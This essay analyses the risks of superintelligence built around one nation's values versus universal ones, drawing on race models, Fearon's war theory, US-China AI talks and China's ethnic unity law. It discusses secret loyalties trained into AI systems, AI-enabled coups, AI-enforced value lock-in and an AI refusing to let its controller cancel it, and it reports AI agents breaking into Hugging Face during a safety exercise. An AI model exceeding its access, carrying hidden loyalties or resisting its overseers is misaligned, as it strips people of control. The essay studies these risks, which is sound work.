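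Yudkowsky then imagined terrorists who were competent and feared that their own errors might ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling the programmer to implement the Qur'an is pointless, because he would never do it. He might accept only advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to rely on a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Islam. The terrorists could accept this because they expect that people who knew more would see the truth of Islam.

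Bostrom gave his own version in *Superintelligence*. Programmers who built such an AI would have no more say over the future than anyone else, so there would be less reason to fight over who built it, and rivals could cooperate on safety. He also argued that people with opposed beliefs could each hope to win completely. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both reject any compromise about girls' schooling, but each thinks better-informed people would agree with him, so both might accept an AI that does what such people would want.

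This kind of peace depends partly on nobody knowing the result in advance. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop the launch. He said he would want the terrorists to put safeguards around this step, so that they kept expecting Islam to triumph and would "not be tempted to meddle". If the Swedish humanist learned beforehand that humanity's corrected wishes favoured the Taliban, he would have a new reason to sabotage the launch.

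Yudkowsky asked whether projects that were all morally cautious would still have something to fight over, and said he didn't know. Builders may also want money, prestige or possession of the off switch. The argument also works only on rivals who believe it. A Chinese general who read an American laboratory's promise to serve everyone would have to believe that the laboratory meant it, that its engineers could do it, and that Washington would let them. OpenAI's talk of "US-led rails" would not reassure him.

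### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how hostility between developers affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

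A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues noted that some teams might prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but left them out.

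They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which each team's choice is the best reply to the choices of the others. The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

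s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the enmity halves the safety level, and so does doubling the number of teams.

The paper's other formulas cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For two teams and a μ of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about capability | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
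|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 39% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 10% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the pattern is informative. Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but knowledge about capability usually does, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who can see a rival close behind has more reason to drop precautions than one who can't see any rivals.

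A government that publishes its AI's values therefore raises or lowers enmity, whereas publishing how close its engineers are to finishing can make a race more dangerous even if nobody's aims have changed. The effect of publishing progress also depends on the level of enmity. At 0.1 or 0.5, the teams are safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or "agreeing to common aims". Yudkowsky's proposal is an example of the last, since a target that both sides accept is a common aim. But enmity depends only on how bad a team thinks it would be if its rival won, so a national target could also produce low enmity if the rival's AI would leave other nations alone.

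The model is also much simpler than any real race. All teams feel the same enmity, only one can win, and none can negotiate, inspect a rival or change course after seeing what the others do.

### When does cutting corners pay?

A smaller example, with illustrative numbers, shows how enmity changes a single decision. Two countries are building a superintelligence, and the rival has a safety level of 0.9. If our country also chooses 0.9, each has an even chance of winning. If our country cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 0.7. As in the model, our country values its own safe victory at 1, the rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

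- Staying careful is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e), which comes to 0.9 − 0.45e.
- Cutting safety is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e), which comes to 0.76 − 0.27e.

The cut raises the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 24%, and a country benefits from it only if enmity is above about 0.78. A country that considers its rival's safe victory half as good as its own is better off staying careful, but one that considers it barely better than a disaster gains by cutting corners, even though it knows the danger.

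The answer changes if the rival has already cut its safety to 0.7. Our country could stay at 0.9 and have only a 0.3 chance of winning, which is worth 0.76 − 0.49e. Or it could match the rival and restore the even chance, which is worth 0.7 − 0.35e. Matching is the better choice when enmity (e) is above about 0.43.

At an enmity between 0.43 and 0.78, each country should be careful only if it expects the other to be. Both do better when both are careful, but a false report that the rival has dismissed its safety staff could start a race that neither wanted. In this range, each side's beliefs about the other's precautions matter as much as its opinion of the other's values.

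### Two regions or one world

Instead of racing to settle who gets what, two powers could agree that each will run its own part of the world with its own AI. How willing they would be depends on how much each cares about what happens in the other's part. The numbers here are again illustrative.

Suppose each power puts a weight of 0.8 on how its own region is run and 0.2 on how the other's is run. If they divide the world, each gets its way only at home, which is worth 0.8. If they race, each has an even chance of getting its way everywhere or nowhere, which is worth 0.5 on average. Both therefore prefer division, even before counting the resources used in a race and its dangers.

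Two powers with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 each have a doctrine about how everyone should live, and each cares as much about whether people follow it abroad as at home. Dividing the world is worth 0.5 to each, the same as an even chance of total victory, so all they gain by dividing it is avoiding the race. Two governments that sincerely want the good of all humanity, but disagree about what it is, may therefore find it harder to reach a settlement than two that mostly care about themselves.

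The main weakness in the case for universal targets as a route to peace is that they remove the motive to fight only if both sides accept the same target and trust each other to interpret it the same way. American and Chinese officials both say they believe in freedom and democracy, but they still care which country leads in AI.

Agreeing on a division is harder when one side is stronger. Suppose each power puts a weight of 0.8 on its own region and 0.2 on the other's. A power with a 90% chance of total victory values the race at 0.9, so it would turn down an equal division, which is worth only 0.8. The weaker power could still offer it 60% control of the weaker power's region. The stronger power would then get 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the weaker would get 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, instead of the 0.1 it expects from racing. The deal is unfair, and people in the weaker region might hate it, but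 both governments would prefer it to a race.

These weights also help explain where enmity comes from. Assume each power considers total defeat no better than an AI disaster. If a rival with an 0.8 weight on its own region would leave ours alone after winning, its victory is worth 0.8 to us and our enmity is 0.2. In the example about cutting corners, we should stay careful whatever the rival does. If the rival would take over everything, our enmity is 1, and we should cut corners whatever it does. If it has declared nothing and we think these two outcomes are equally likely, our enmity averages 0.6, so we should be careful only if we trust the rival to be careful too.

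A declaration that rivals believed would reduce this uncertainty, but it could either reassure or alarm them, depending on whether the values were meant only for use at home or were also to be spread abroad. A declaration that "our AI will serve the nation" leaves open how the AI will treat everyone else.

It is hard to know how much weight real governments give to their own region compared with others. China's rules on core socialist values apply only in the mainland, which suggests a strong interest in the home region. But the WanJuan dataset and the American Action Plan suggest that both governments care about other regions too, though influencing a foreign chatbot is a much smaller aim than governing the people who use it.

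### Information and promises

Even powers that would both gain from a deal sometimes fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), a political science paper, tries to explain why. Suppose two states have $100 to divide, but either can instead start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Because both lose money by fighting, such a split always exists, provided that the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize finely enough. A good explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they fail to reach a bargain that would leave both better off.

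One of his explanations is that each state knows things the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. If both states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff expected an even chance of winning if his forces attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe boasts, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

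Aims can be as hard to communicate as strength. A government with limited aims would like its rivals to know this, but a government that wanted to rule the world would make the same announcement. The announcement is more convincing if it involves giving up something that an ambitious government would keep. For example, a ministry that claims to want national values only at home could stop funding foreign-language versions of its ideological training data. A threatening declaration isn't fully reliable either, because, as Fearon points out, states sometimes exaggerate how far their interests reach to gain a reputation for toughness.

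His other main explanation is that states cannot always bind themselves to keep a bargain. More honesty doesn't help here. He shows that two states may fight even if each understands the other's motives perfectly and both want to avoid a war.

The difficulty is greatest when one side is about to become much stronger. Imagine that two states divide $100 every year for ten years, and that from the second year on, one of them will be certain to win any war and can therefore demand everything. The most it can offer the declining state is the whole $100 in the first year. A war now would give the declining state an even chance of winning the full $1,000, which is worth $500 minus the cost of the war. If the war would cost it less than $400, it does better to attack. As Fearon explains, a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will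 have to accept.

Superintelligence could produce a shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to it. The essay estimates a probability above 50% that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, meaning that other countries could no longer constrain it. That country could then break any earlier treaty without fear of punishment. The estimate is one writer's judgement and isn't based on a calculation, but the argument holds as long as rivals consider the risk serious.

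A country might therefore sincerely publish a modest national target and still frighten its rivals, who could believe its present leaders but worry about the next ones. A promise to serve all humanity has the same weakness, because whoever controls a superintelligence built for everyone might later rebuild it for a few, unless they had really given up the power to do so.

Fearon also considered prizes that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne, but found them less convincing as a cause of war because states can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The two powers with rival universal doctrines could likewise draw lots over whose doctrine the AI follows. The lottery is worth 0.5 to each, as much as a race, and it avoids the race's dangers. But the loser would have to hand the future to a doctrine it considered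 evil, so it would probably back out. This supports Powell (2006), who argues that conflicts over seemingly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

Some concessions make the commitment problem worse because they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands, apparently because he thought they were necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two sides then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Similarly, if Washington sold Beijing more advanced computer chips as part of a settlement, it might also help Beijing bargain harder next time.

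In Fearon's model, a rising state can sometimes escape the problem by limiting its new strength, because this removes the weaker state's reason to attack. By this reasoning, a country ahead in AI could make itself safer by letting a rival catch up somewhat, though few politicians would want to defend that in an election.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have openly national aims for AI but began formal talks about its risks anyway, though the first attempts went badly. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed the dangers at a high level in 2023 and that American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland the next year. The Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan,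 then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any proposed limit on a capability as a trap.

His remark describes a problem of private information, because a rival can't tell whether a limit is proposed out of fear of accidents or to keep it behind. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, they considered wider talks again in May 2026 because the abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed both.

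China and the US held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, each government announced a continuing dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the descriptions are otherwise nearly identical. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

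The American and Chinese names for the talks differ less than they appear to. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not limit the talks to systems far more capable than humans. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

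On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the next round, which the two governments planned to hold in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep humans in command of the technology, and hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

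In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that before the channel could operate, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites in either country. This had happened recently, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

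If an American agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Wuhan, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick, credible explanation through such a channel could stop them from retaliating. But the channel would do little about Fearon's commitment problem. The announced plans don't cover whose values a superintelligence would follow, or what the country that built one would promise the other.

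The talks are therefore weak evidence about the effects of declaring values. Both countries had published national aims for AI before September and still agreed to talk, but there is no sign that the declarations helped. Fear of accidents, which both sides share whatever their values, seems a better explanation for the agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

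### What verification would add

A government declares what it wants a rival to believe, and verification lets the rival check whether it is true. According to the LessWrong essay, satellites can reveal a country's data centres, but not which algorithms run inside them. It is harder still to find out what a finished model can do if its developers keep it for their own use. Spies may learn some of this, but a government can't easily cite their findings in a negotiation.

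Checking safety precautions could help the most. In the example about cutting corners, a country gained by lowering its safety from 0.9 to 0.7 because the rival stayed at 0.9. If inspectors reported the cut quickly enough for the rival to match it before either country finished, both would end up at 0.7 with an even chance of winning. Each would then have an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.35e, compared with 0.9 − 0.45e if both stayed careful. Caution is better at every enmity from 0 to 1, so even countries that saw no difference between a rival's victory and a disaster would have a reason to keep their precautions.

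Checking capability is riskier. In the race model, teams often take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that a country might become more worried when it learned what its adversary had built. Inspecting a model's safety tests usually reveals how capable the model is. The two governments could use a neutral body that sees the results and tells each side only whether the other has kept to the agreed precautions, but they would have to trust that body not to leak the results.

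To check whether a model meets its declared target, outsiders would need to question it themselves. They would also need proof that the model they tested is the one in use and that nobody has retrained it since. Even if Chinese and American inspectors each found that the other country's model treats questions about both countries fairly, either government could change its model the following week.

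No inspection can reveal what a government will do once it no longer needs to keep its word. The essay suggests two remedies. One is better lie detection, which could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, but not whether their successors will. The other is to build an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. A superintelligence could then follow national values at home and still be designed to protect foreigners.

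That refusal would reassure rivals only if the country's own government couldn't remove it. But making an AI's values impossible to change would also lock in its makers' mistakes. A narrower design might require both governments' approval to change the rule against overpowering other nations, while letting each country revise the rest of its AI's values by itself. This would be useful only while neither side could seize the machines or secretly build another AI.

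## What would happen to outsiders and dissenters under a superintelligence with one nation's values?

Suppose two countries share a river. The upstream country has an AI that bargains hard for its own farmers, and the downstream country has lawyers, its own AI and a small army. The upstream farmers get somewhat more water, but nobody downstream goes thirsty. If the upstream AI were instead a superintelligence with the same goal, able to outplan any government and disable any weapon, the downstream country could not resist it, and its farmers would get only the water the superintelligence left them.

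Two of the usual conditions for favoring compatriots are that outsiders have effective protectors and that the favored side's power is limited. Neither would hold under a system able to overrule every other power. Outsiders' basic rights would then depend on whether the system's makers included them in the values they gave it. Favoritism that is acceptable in one negotiator among many may therefore be wrong in a system that decides the outcome alone.

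Dissenters at home would also lose protection. Today, a citizen who rejects her government's values can vote against it, move abroad, or hope that the official who reads her file is lazy or sympathetic. A superintelligence could take away all three options.

### Three fates for outsiders

What happens to outsiders depends on what the target contains.

| Fate | Feature of the target that leads to it | What happens at the river |
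|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Only the nation's own people are beneficiaries | The AI diverts the water, because downstream harvests count for nothing |
| Rule by foreign values | Outsiders are beneficiaries too, but the nation's values define their good, and the target has no territorial limit | The AI builds canals and clinics downstream and runs the schools there by upstream custom |
| Treatment as enemies | The AI must protect something that outsiders could threaten | The AI disarms the downstream country, because a desperate neighbour might blow up the dam |

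Neglect can kill people even without hostility. Suppose a dam would benefit citizens by 10 units and harm foreigners by 200. If harm to foreigners counts for nothing, the AI builds the dam. If it counts a hundredth as much as harm to citizens, the 200 shrinks to 2 and the AI still builds it. At a tenth, the harm counts as 20 and the AI does not build the dam. Even a modest weight on foreigners would prevent the worst projects, but a superintelligence would probably find many others whose benefits to citizens narrowly exceed the discounted harm to foreigners, and the harm would add up.

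A government that sincerely wishes everyone well can still subject people to foreign values. A foreign nurse could ignore advice from an AI assistant with one nation's values, but not a system that used those values to decide what her children learned and which jobs she could take.

How badly an AI treats suspected enemies depends on which harms it counts. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a foreign engineer will sabotage a dam. If its values give no weight to imprisoning innocent people, it locks him up, because even a tiny risk of sabotage is reason enough. If its values treat imprisoning him as a hundredth as bad as the sabotage, it leaves him free, because imprisoning him is then worse than a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotage.

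### Preventing "undermining national unity"

China's standard for chatbots uses the phrase "undermining national unity" to limit what a program may write. A chatbot can comply by declining to answer. An increasingly powerful AI with the goal of preventing anyone from undermining national unity would have to stop other people from doing so. The standard does not require this, but changing a few words would turn its limit into such a goal.

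The same line of the standard forbids "incitement of separatism", which requires urging others to break away. But a person can undermine unity without meaning to, for example by publishing accurate figures on how unequally the state divides spending among provinces. The State Administration for Market Regulation doesn't define either term in the standard.

China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since 1 July 2026, gives some idea of how officials might enforce such a duty. It concerns relations among the country's ethnic groups rather than keeping the state whole, and it isn't a law about AI. *2026 Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress Comparison* (Wei, 2026) sets out the final text alongside the drafts. Article 52 directs authorities to look for major risks in ethnic affairs and warn of them early. Article 54 lets citizens report people who undermine ethnic unity,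 and Article 61 penalizes network operators who neglect their duties under the law. Officials who fail to act face discipline under Article 57. The law also provides for action against anyone who refuses people a job or a service because of their ethnicity (Article 59). But according to Amnesty International's *China* (2026), the terms of the law's central prohibition are broad and undefined, which invites arbitrary enforcement.

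Suppose a teacher in a border province wants to write an essay arguing that the province should keep more of the money from its mines. A chatbot with the unity rule refuses to help, so she writes it herself. A more powerful system that searches websites for the police finds the essay within seconds and has it deleted. A busy official might have missed it, or a friendly editor might have pretended not to see it. A superintelligence could predict from her reading that she was about to write the essay. It might then arrange a better job for her in the capital so that she loses interest in the mines, without anyone punishing her or any human rights group hearing of the case.

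Her brother emigrated to Melbourne and broadcasts about the province in their language. He can ignore the chatbot and use another. A system that works for the police threatens him more, because Article 63 of the ethnic unity law makes people abroad legally responsible for acts against China that undermine ethnic unity. Khaosod English's *China says it can hold people abroad accountable under ethnic unity law* (2026) reports that Hu Weilie, the vice justice minister, defended the clause and said its critics had misunderstood the law. Many states prosecute some acts committed abroad, such as plots to attack them, so the clause's reach is less unusual than the vagueness of the offence. Amnesty International has documented how China watches and harasses critics overseas and intimidates their relatives at home.

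The brother still has some protection, because Australia can refuse to hand him over. If a superintelligence could overrule Australia, his safety would depend entirely on how it interpreted "undermining". The superintelligence could also make sure that nobody received his broadcasts.

In a disputed territory, whoever defines the nation's borders for a superintelligence also decides whether the people there count as dissenters or as foreigners. Taiwan, which has more than 20 million people, governs itself, but Beijing claims it. StratNews Global reports fears in Taiwan that the ethnic unity law could give Beijing another legal basis for pursuing people it regards as supporters of independence. A chatbot can do little more than repeat Beijing's position, but a superintelligence that accepted Beijing's claim could treat an election in Taipei, or a foreign government that sold the island weapons,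 as a threat to national unity. If its definition of China excluded Taiwan, the same instruction to follow China's values would give it no reason to interfere.

### Protecting human rights everywhere

Now suppose the AI must "protect human rights everywhere". As a chatbot, it helps the teacher edit her essay. As a more powerful system, it refuses to search for her writing, and as a superintelligence, it stops the police from arresting her. At every stage, she is better off than under the unity duty. But if her essay also urges the province to expel recent migrants, her freedom to speak conflicts with their protection from discrimination, and the AI has to decide which matters more.

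To protect her brother fully, the AI must also protect his relatives from pressure, and to do that it must overrule their government at home. Chinese officials could see this as an attack. According to Reset DOC's *The Limits of China’s New Ethnic Unity Law under International Law*, the law targets acts that use human rights, among other "excuses", to disparage or contain China. Two superintelligences with these opposed duties would each treat the other's work as an offence. If only one existed, the question of who was right would never be judged fairly.

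Taiwan is difficult for this AI too. Human rights treaties recognize the right of peoples to self-determination but don't specify who counts as a people. The AI could limit itself to preventing an invasion, which would save many lives. But to be certain of success, it would have to disarm one of the world's largest armies, and because its commitment applies "everywhere", it would have to do the same in every similar dispute.

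An AI that claims to serve all humanity would also intervene in private life. Suppose the elders of a village arrange all the marriages. The AI could quickly end the custom, and some of the young women would be grateful. Others might have wanted to change it themselves or keep a milder version, and for them this would be rule by foreign values. If the elders resist, the AI may come to treat them as enemies of human rights, which is close to what Schmitt feared from wars fought in the name of humanity.

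*Position* (2026), a paper whose full title calls for aligning AI "to our aspirations, not our flaws", defends a common floor of values over local preferences. It argues that an AI that followed local preferences would fluently justify favoritism towards one's own group and so help keep bad institutions in place. This is a good objection to the unity AI, because citizens may agree with their government's view only because they have never heard a case against it. But the paper concedes that people who have captured a state "retain coercive tools no AI can block", and it doesn't claim that a common floor would make AI impossible to weaponize.

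The human rights duty is clearly better for the teacher and her brother, because it gives them a claim against both their government and the AI. It isn't clearly safer for the village, or for a region where two sides both appeal to rights. The trouble there comes more from the duty's unlimited reach than from its values.

### From the nation to its ruler

A nation can't give an AI orders, so somebody has to give them in its name. If citizens disagree about what the nation needs, the simplest rule to program is to take orders from the head of government. Where a ruling party already claims to embody the nation, this may not look like a change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law From Autonomy to Assimilation* describes the law as part of a deepening merger of party ideology and state law under Xi.

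It could happen in a democracy too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. Anyone who attempted this in the past needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, when hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take over, the attempt collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, nobody is left to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers:

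- Developers may openly build systems that are loyal to one leader, such as military robots that obey the president whatever the law requires.
- Someone may secretly train a loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. If those systems help to build the next generation, they can pass the loyalty on.
- A few people may have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else falls behind.

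Suppose a president loses an election, claims the count was fraudulent, and orders the national AI to close parliament. If the AI's goal is to protect the nation as the president directs, it has no reason to refuse. It should refuse if its goal is to follow the constitution and the courts, unless someone has hidden another instruction in it.

Secret loyalties and exclusive access are just as possible when an AI is meant to serve all humanity as when it is meant to serve one nation. The head of a company that builds AI "for humanity" could train the system to obey him without changing the company's mission statement. Open loyalty to one person is easier to introduce in a national AI, because people already expect soldiers to obey a head of state, whereas humanity as a whole has no commander.

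### How values could become permanent

Most rulers who wanted their values to last forever have failed, because they died, their successors disagreed or outsiders conquered them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these obstacles. They consider the world's values locked in when powerful actors, who might earlier have adopted many different values, are unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set. Values can still change within that set.

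Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, recounts how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making disloyal ones.
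3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replace its AI workers with copies of it. Each copy would start with the same loyalty, whereas human supporters can lose faith.

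A regime doesn't need all of this on the first day. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in every period. It has a 59% chance of surviving five periods and a 35% chance of surviving ten, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. Dissenters who wait for the regime to weaken are relying on this constant risk. If the regime instead halves the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never falling.

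Dissent might also disappear without repression. If most new minds are AI systems and a ruler chooses their preferences, he can fill the country with beings who sincerely support him. Forethought points out that such a regime wouldn't need to watch its citizens.

Values could also narrow without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, values can converge on a consensus that leaves most or all subgroups worse off than they would otherwise be. If developers add a fixed list of values, it keeps pulling subcultures towards the centre, even if their members have little contact with one another. This happens whether the list is national or universal. These mathematical results depend on the model's assumptions, so they don't show how fast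 values would narrow in a real country.

Lock-in isn't certain, because a ruler may change his mind or give up power, and an AI may misunderstand the constitution it guards. MacAskill says he isn't confident that lock-in will occur, but he thinks it is fairly likely. He adds that people with power have an obvious motive to keep it, since it helps them promote whatever they value. They may also think it reckless to leave the future open to people with terrible values.

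### Bounded and unbounded targets

Defenders of national targets have a strong reply, which is that a government can tell its AI to run schools and courts within its borders and leave the rest of the world alone. A mission to help humanity has no natural stopping point, because someone always needs help. And if the people who wrote a universal target made a moral mistake, everyone suffers from it.

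Suppose the world has ten regions, each with its own AI, and each AI independently has a 20% chance of following terribly mistaken values. On average, two of the ten regions will suffer under such an AI, the same expected share as if a single AI with a 20% chance of error ruled them all. But the chance that everyone suffers falls from 20% with one AI to about 1 in 10 million with ten. The chance that at least one region suffers rises from 20% to 89%, but people there could see how others live, and some might escape.

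Competition also helps correct mistakes. Forethought argues that a world government or a single dominant country would lose the outside pressure that has often forced states to change. The reply that appeals to error is therefore good, as long as the regions are independent. If eight of them retrained the same foreign model, most might share its mistakes.

But a target can serve one nation without any limit on where it applies. The unity duty, for example, still applied to the teacher's brother in Melbourne. It is better to consider a target's values separately from where it applies.

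| | Bounded reach | Unbounded reach |
|---|---|---|
| National values | Run our schools and courts by our constitution | Prevent anyone from undermining national unity |
| Universal values | Protect human rights within our borders | Protect human rights everywhere |

Outsiders have more to fear from a national goal without limits than from a bounded goal, whether or not the bounded goal is national. So the reply supports bounded goals, including some national ones, but not an unlimited national goal. Governments that promote their values abroad, as China and the United States both do, are less able to rely on the reply.

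A boundary that stops a foreign AI from ruling dissenters also stops it from rescuing them from their own government. According to Forethought, a country could lock in values within its own borders, and they would last indefinitely if it kept a stable share of world power. Ten permanent regimes are safer for humanity than one, but that would not help someone born under the worst of them.

### Rights for outsiders and limits of territory

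A target could forbid the AI to kill, imprison or silence foreigners, whatever the nation gains. Such a rule would let the brother go on broadcasting and stop the AI from locking up the engineer. It would not protect the teacher, who is a citizen, so the rights have to belong to everyone. It would also leave Taiwan unprotected if the AI used Beijing's map, which shows Taiwan as part of China. A universal target already counts foreigners as beneficiaries, but they need protection against unwanted help. For example, the target could allow the AI to intervene in village life only if someone there asks it to.

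These rights need the government's continuing consent for as long as it can retrain the AI.

A territorial limit would do more to restrain a universal target, since it would confine an AI meant to act everywhere to one territory. But the limit would be hard to word. For example, the AI could build a dam entirely on its own side of a border and cause harvests to fail downstream on the other side. A rule that covers only where the AI acts would allow this, while one that forbids all effects abroad would forbid most trade. In a disputed territory, the limit is useless until both sides agree on the border.

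A territorial limit given to the AI as an instruction also lasts only as long as the controller consents to it. Other countries could enforce the limit without that consent if they could defend themselves. Forethought discusses "defense-dominance", a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Even weak countries could then keep a strong one out. Nobody knows whether advanced technology will favor defenders, and if it did, it would also protect the worst governments from outside pressure.

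### Amendment and inspection

An amendment procedure would let people correct mistakes in either kind of target, but it can fail even if everyone follows it. The American constitution's procedure required three quarters of the states to agree. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, enough to block abolition indefinitely. It took a civil war to end the deadlock. An AI that enforced the constitution perfectly might have prevented both the war and the end of slavery.

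If a superintelligence has one nation's values, foreigners have no vote on them, even when those values determine how much water they get. If its values are meant to serve all humanity, everyone should have a vote, but no existing institution could hold the election. A ruler who controls the procedure for amending the values can also use it to remove outsiders' rights, so the procedure itself needs limits.

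One remedy is to make the target temporary. *Better Futures*, the Forethought essay series that includes MacAskill's, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" in its contents as a way to keep options open. Suppose an AI's authority ends after twenty years unless citizens and neighbouring countries both vote to renew it. The controller would then have to win both votes to carry on, whereas under an ordinary amendment procedure critics have to win a vote to change anything. This safeguard still depends on the controller letting the AI stop on the expiry date, unless the AI refuses to let him cancel it.

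Outside inspectors could look for what makes either target dangerous: a hidden loyalty to one person, a map that counts a neighbouring country as national territory, or a rule that treats critics as threats. But inspectors need the controller's continuing consent more obviously than anyone else, since he can lock them out at any time. They can also only report what they find. Once an AI can overrule every other power, there may be nobody able to act on published proof that it serves one man. Inspection therefore has to begin while other countries, courts or parliaments can still stop the system.

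Forethought describes a treaty that could hold even if one country later wanted to break it. Two countries would design all their police and military AI to obey the treaty, and each would verify that the other had done so. Neither government could then break the treaty by ordering its AI to ignore it. The plan requires people to be able to read an AI's goals from its internal numbers, which MacAskill expects to become possible only with future advances. The countries would also have to agree to the treaty while both are strong enough to insist on terms.

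Such a treaty protects each government from the other, but it may not protect people who have quarrelled with either. The two governments could agree, for instance, to return each other's critics. If Australia signed, the teacher's brother would lose his refuge, and AI systems on both sides would enforce the agreement even after voters in Melbourne regretted it.
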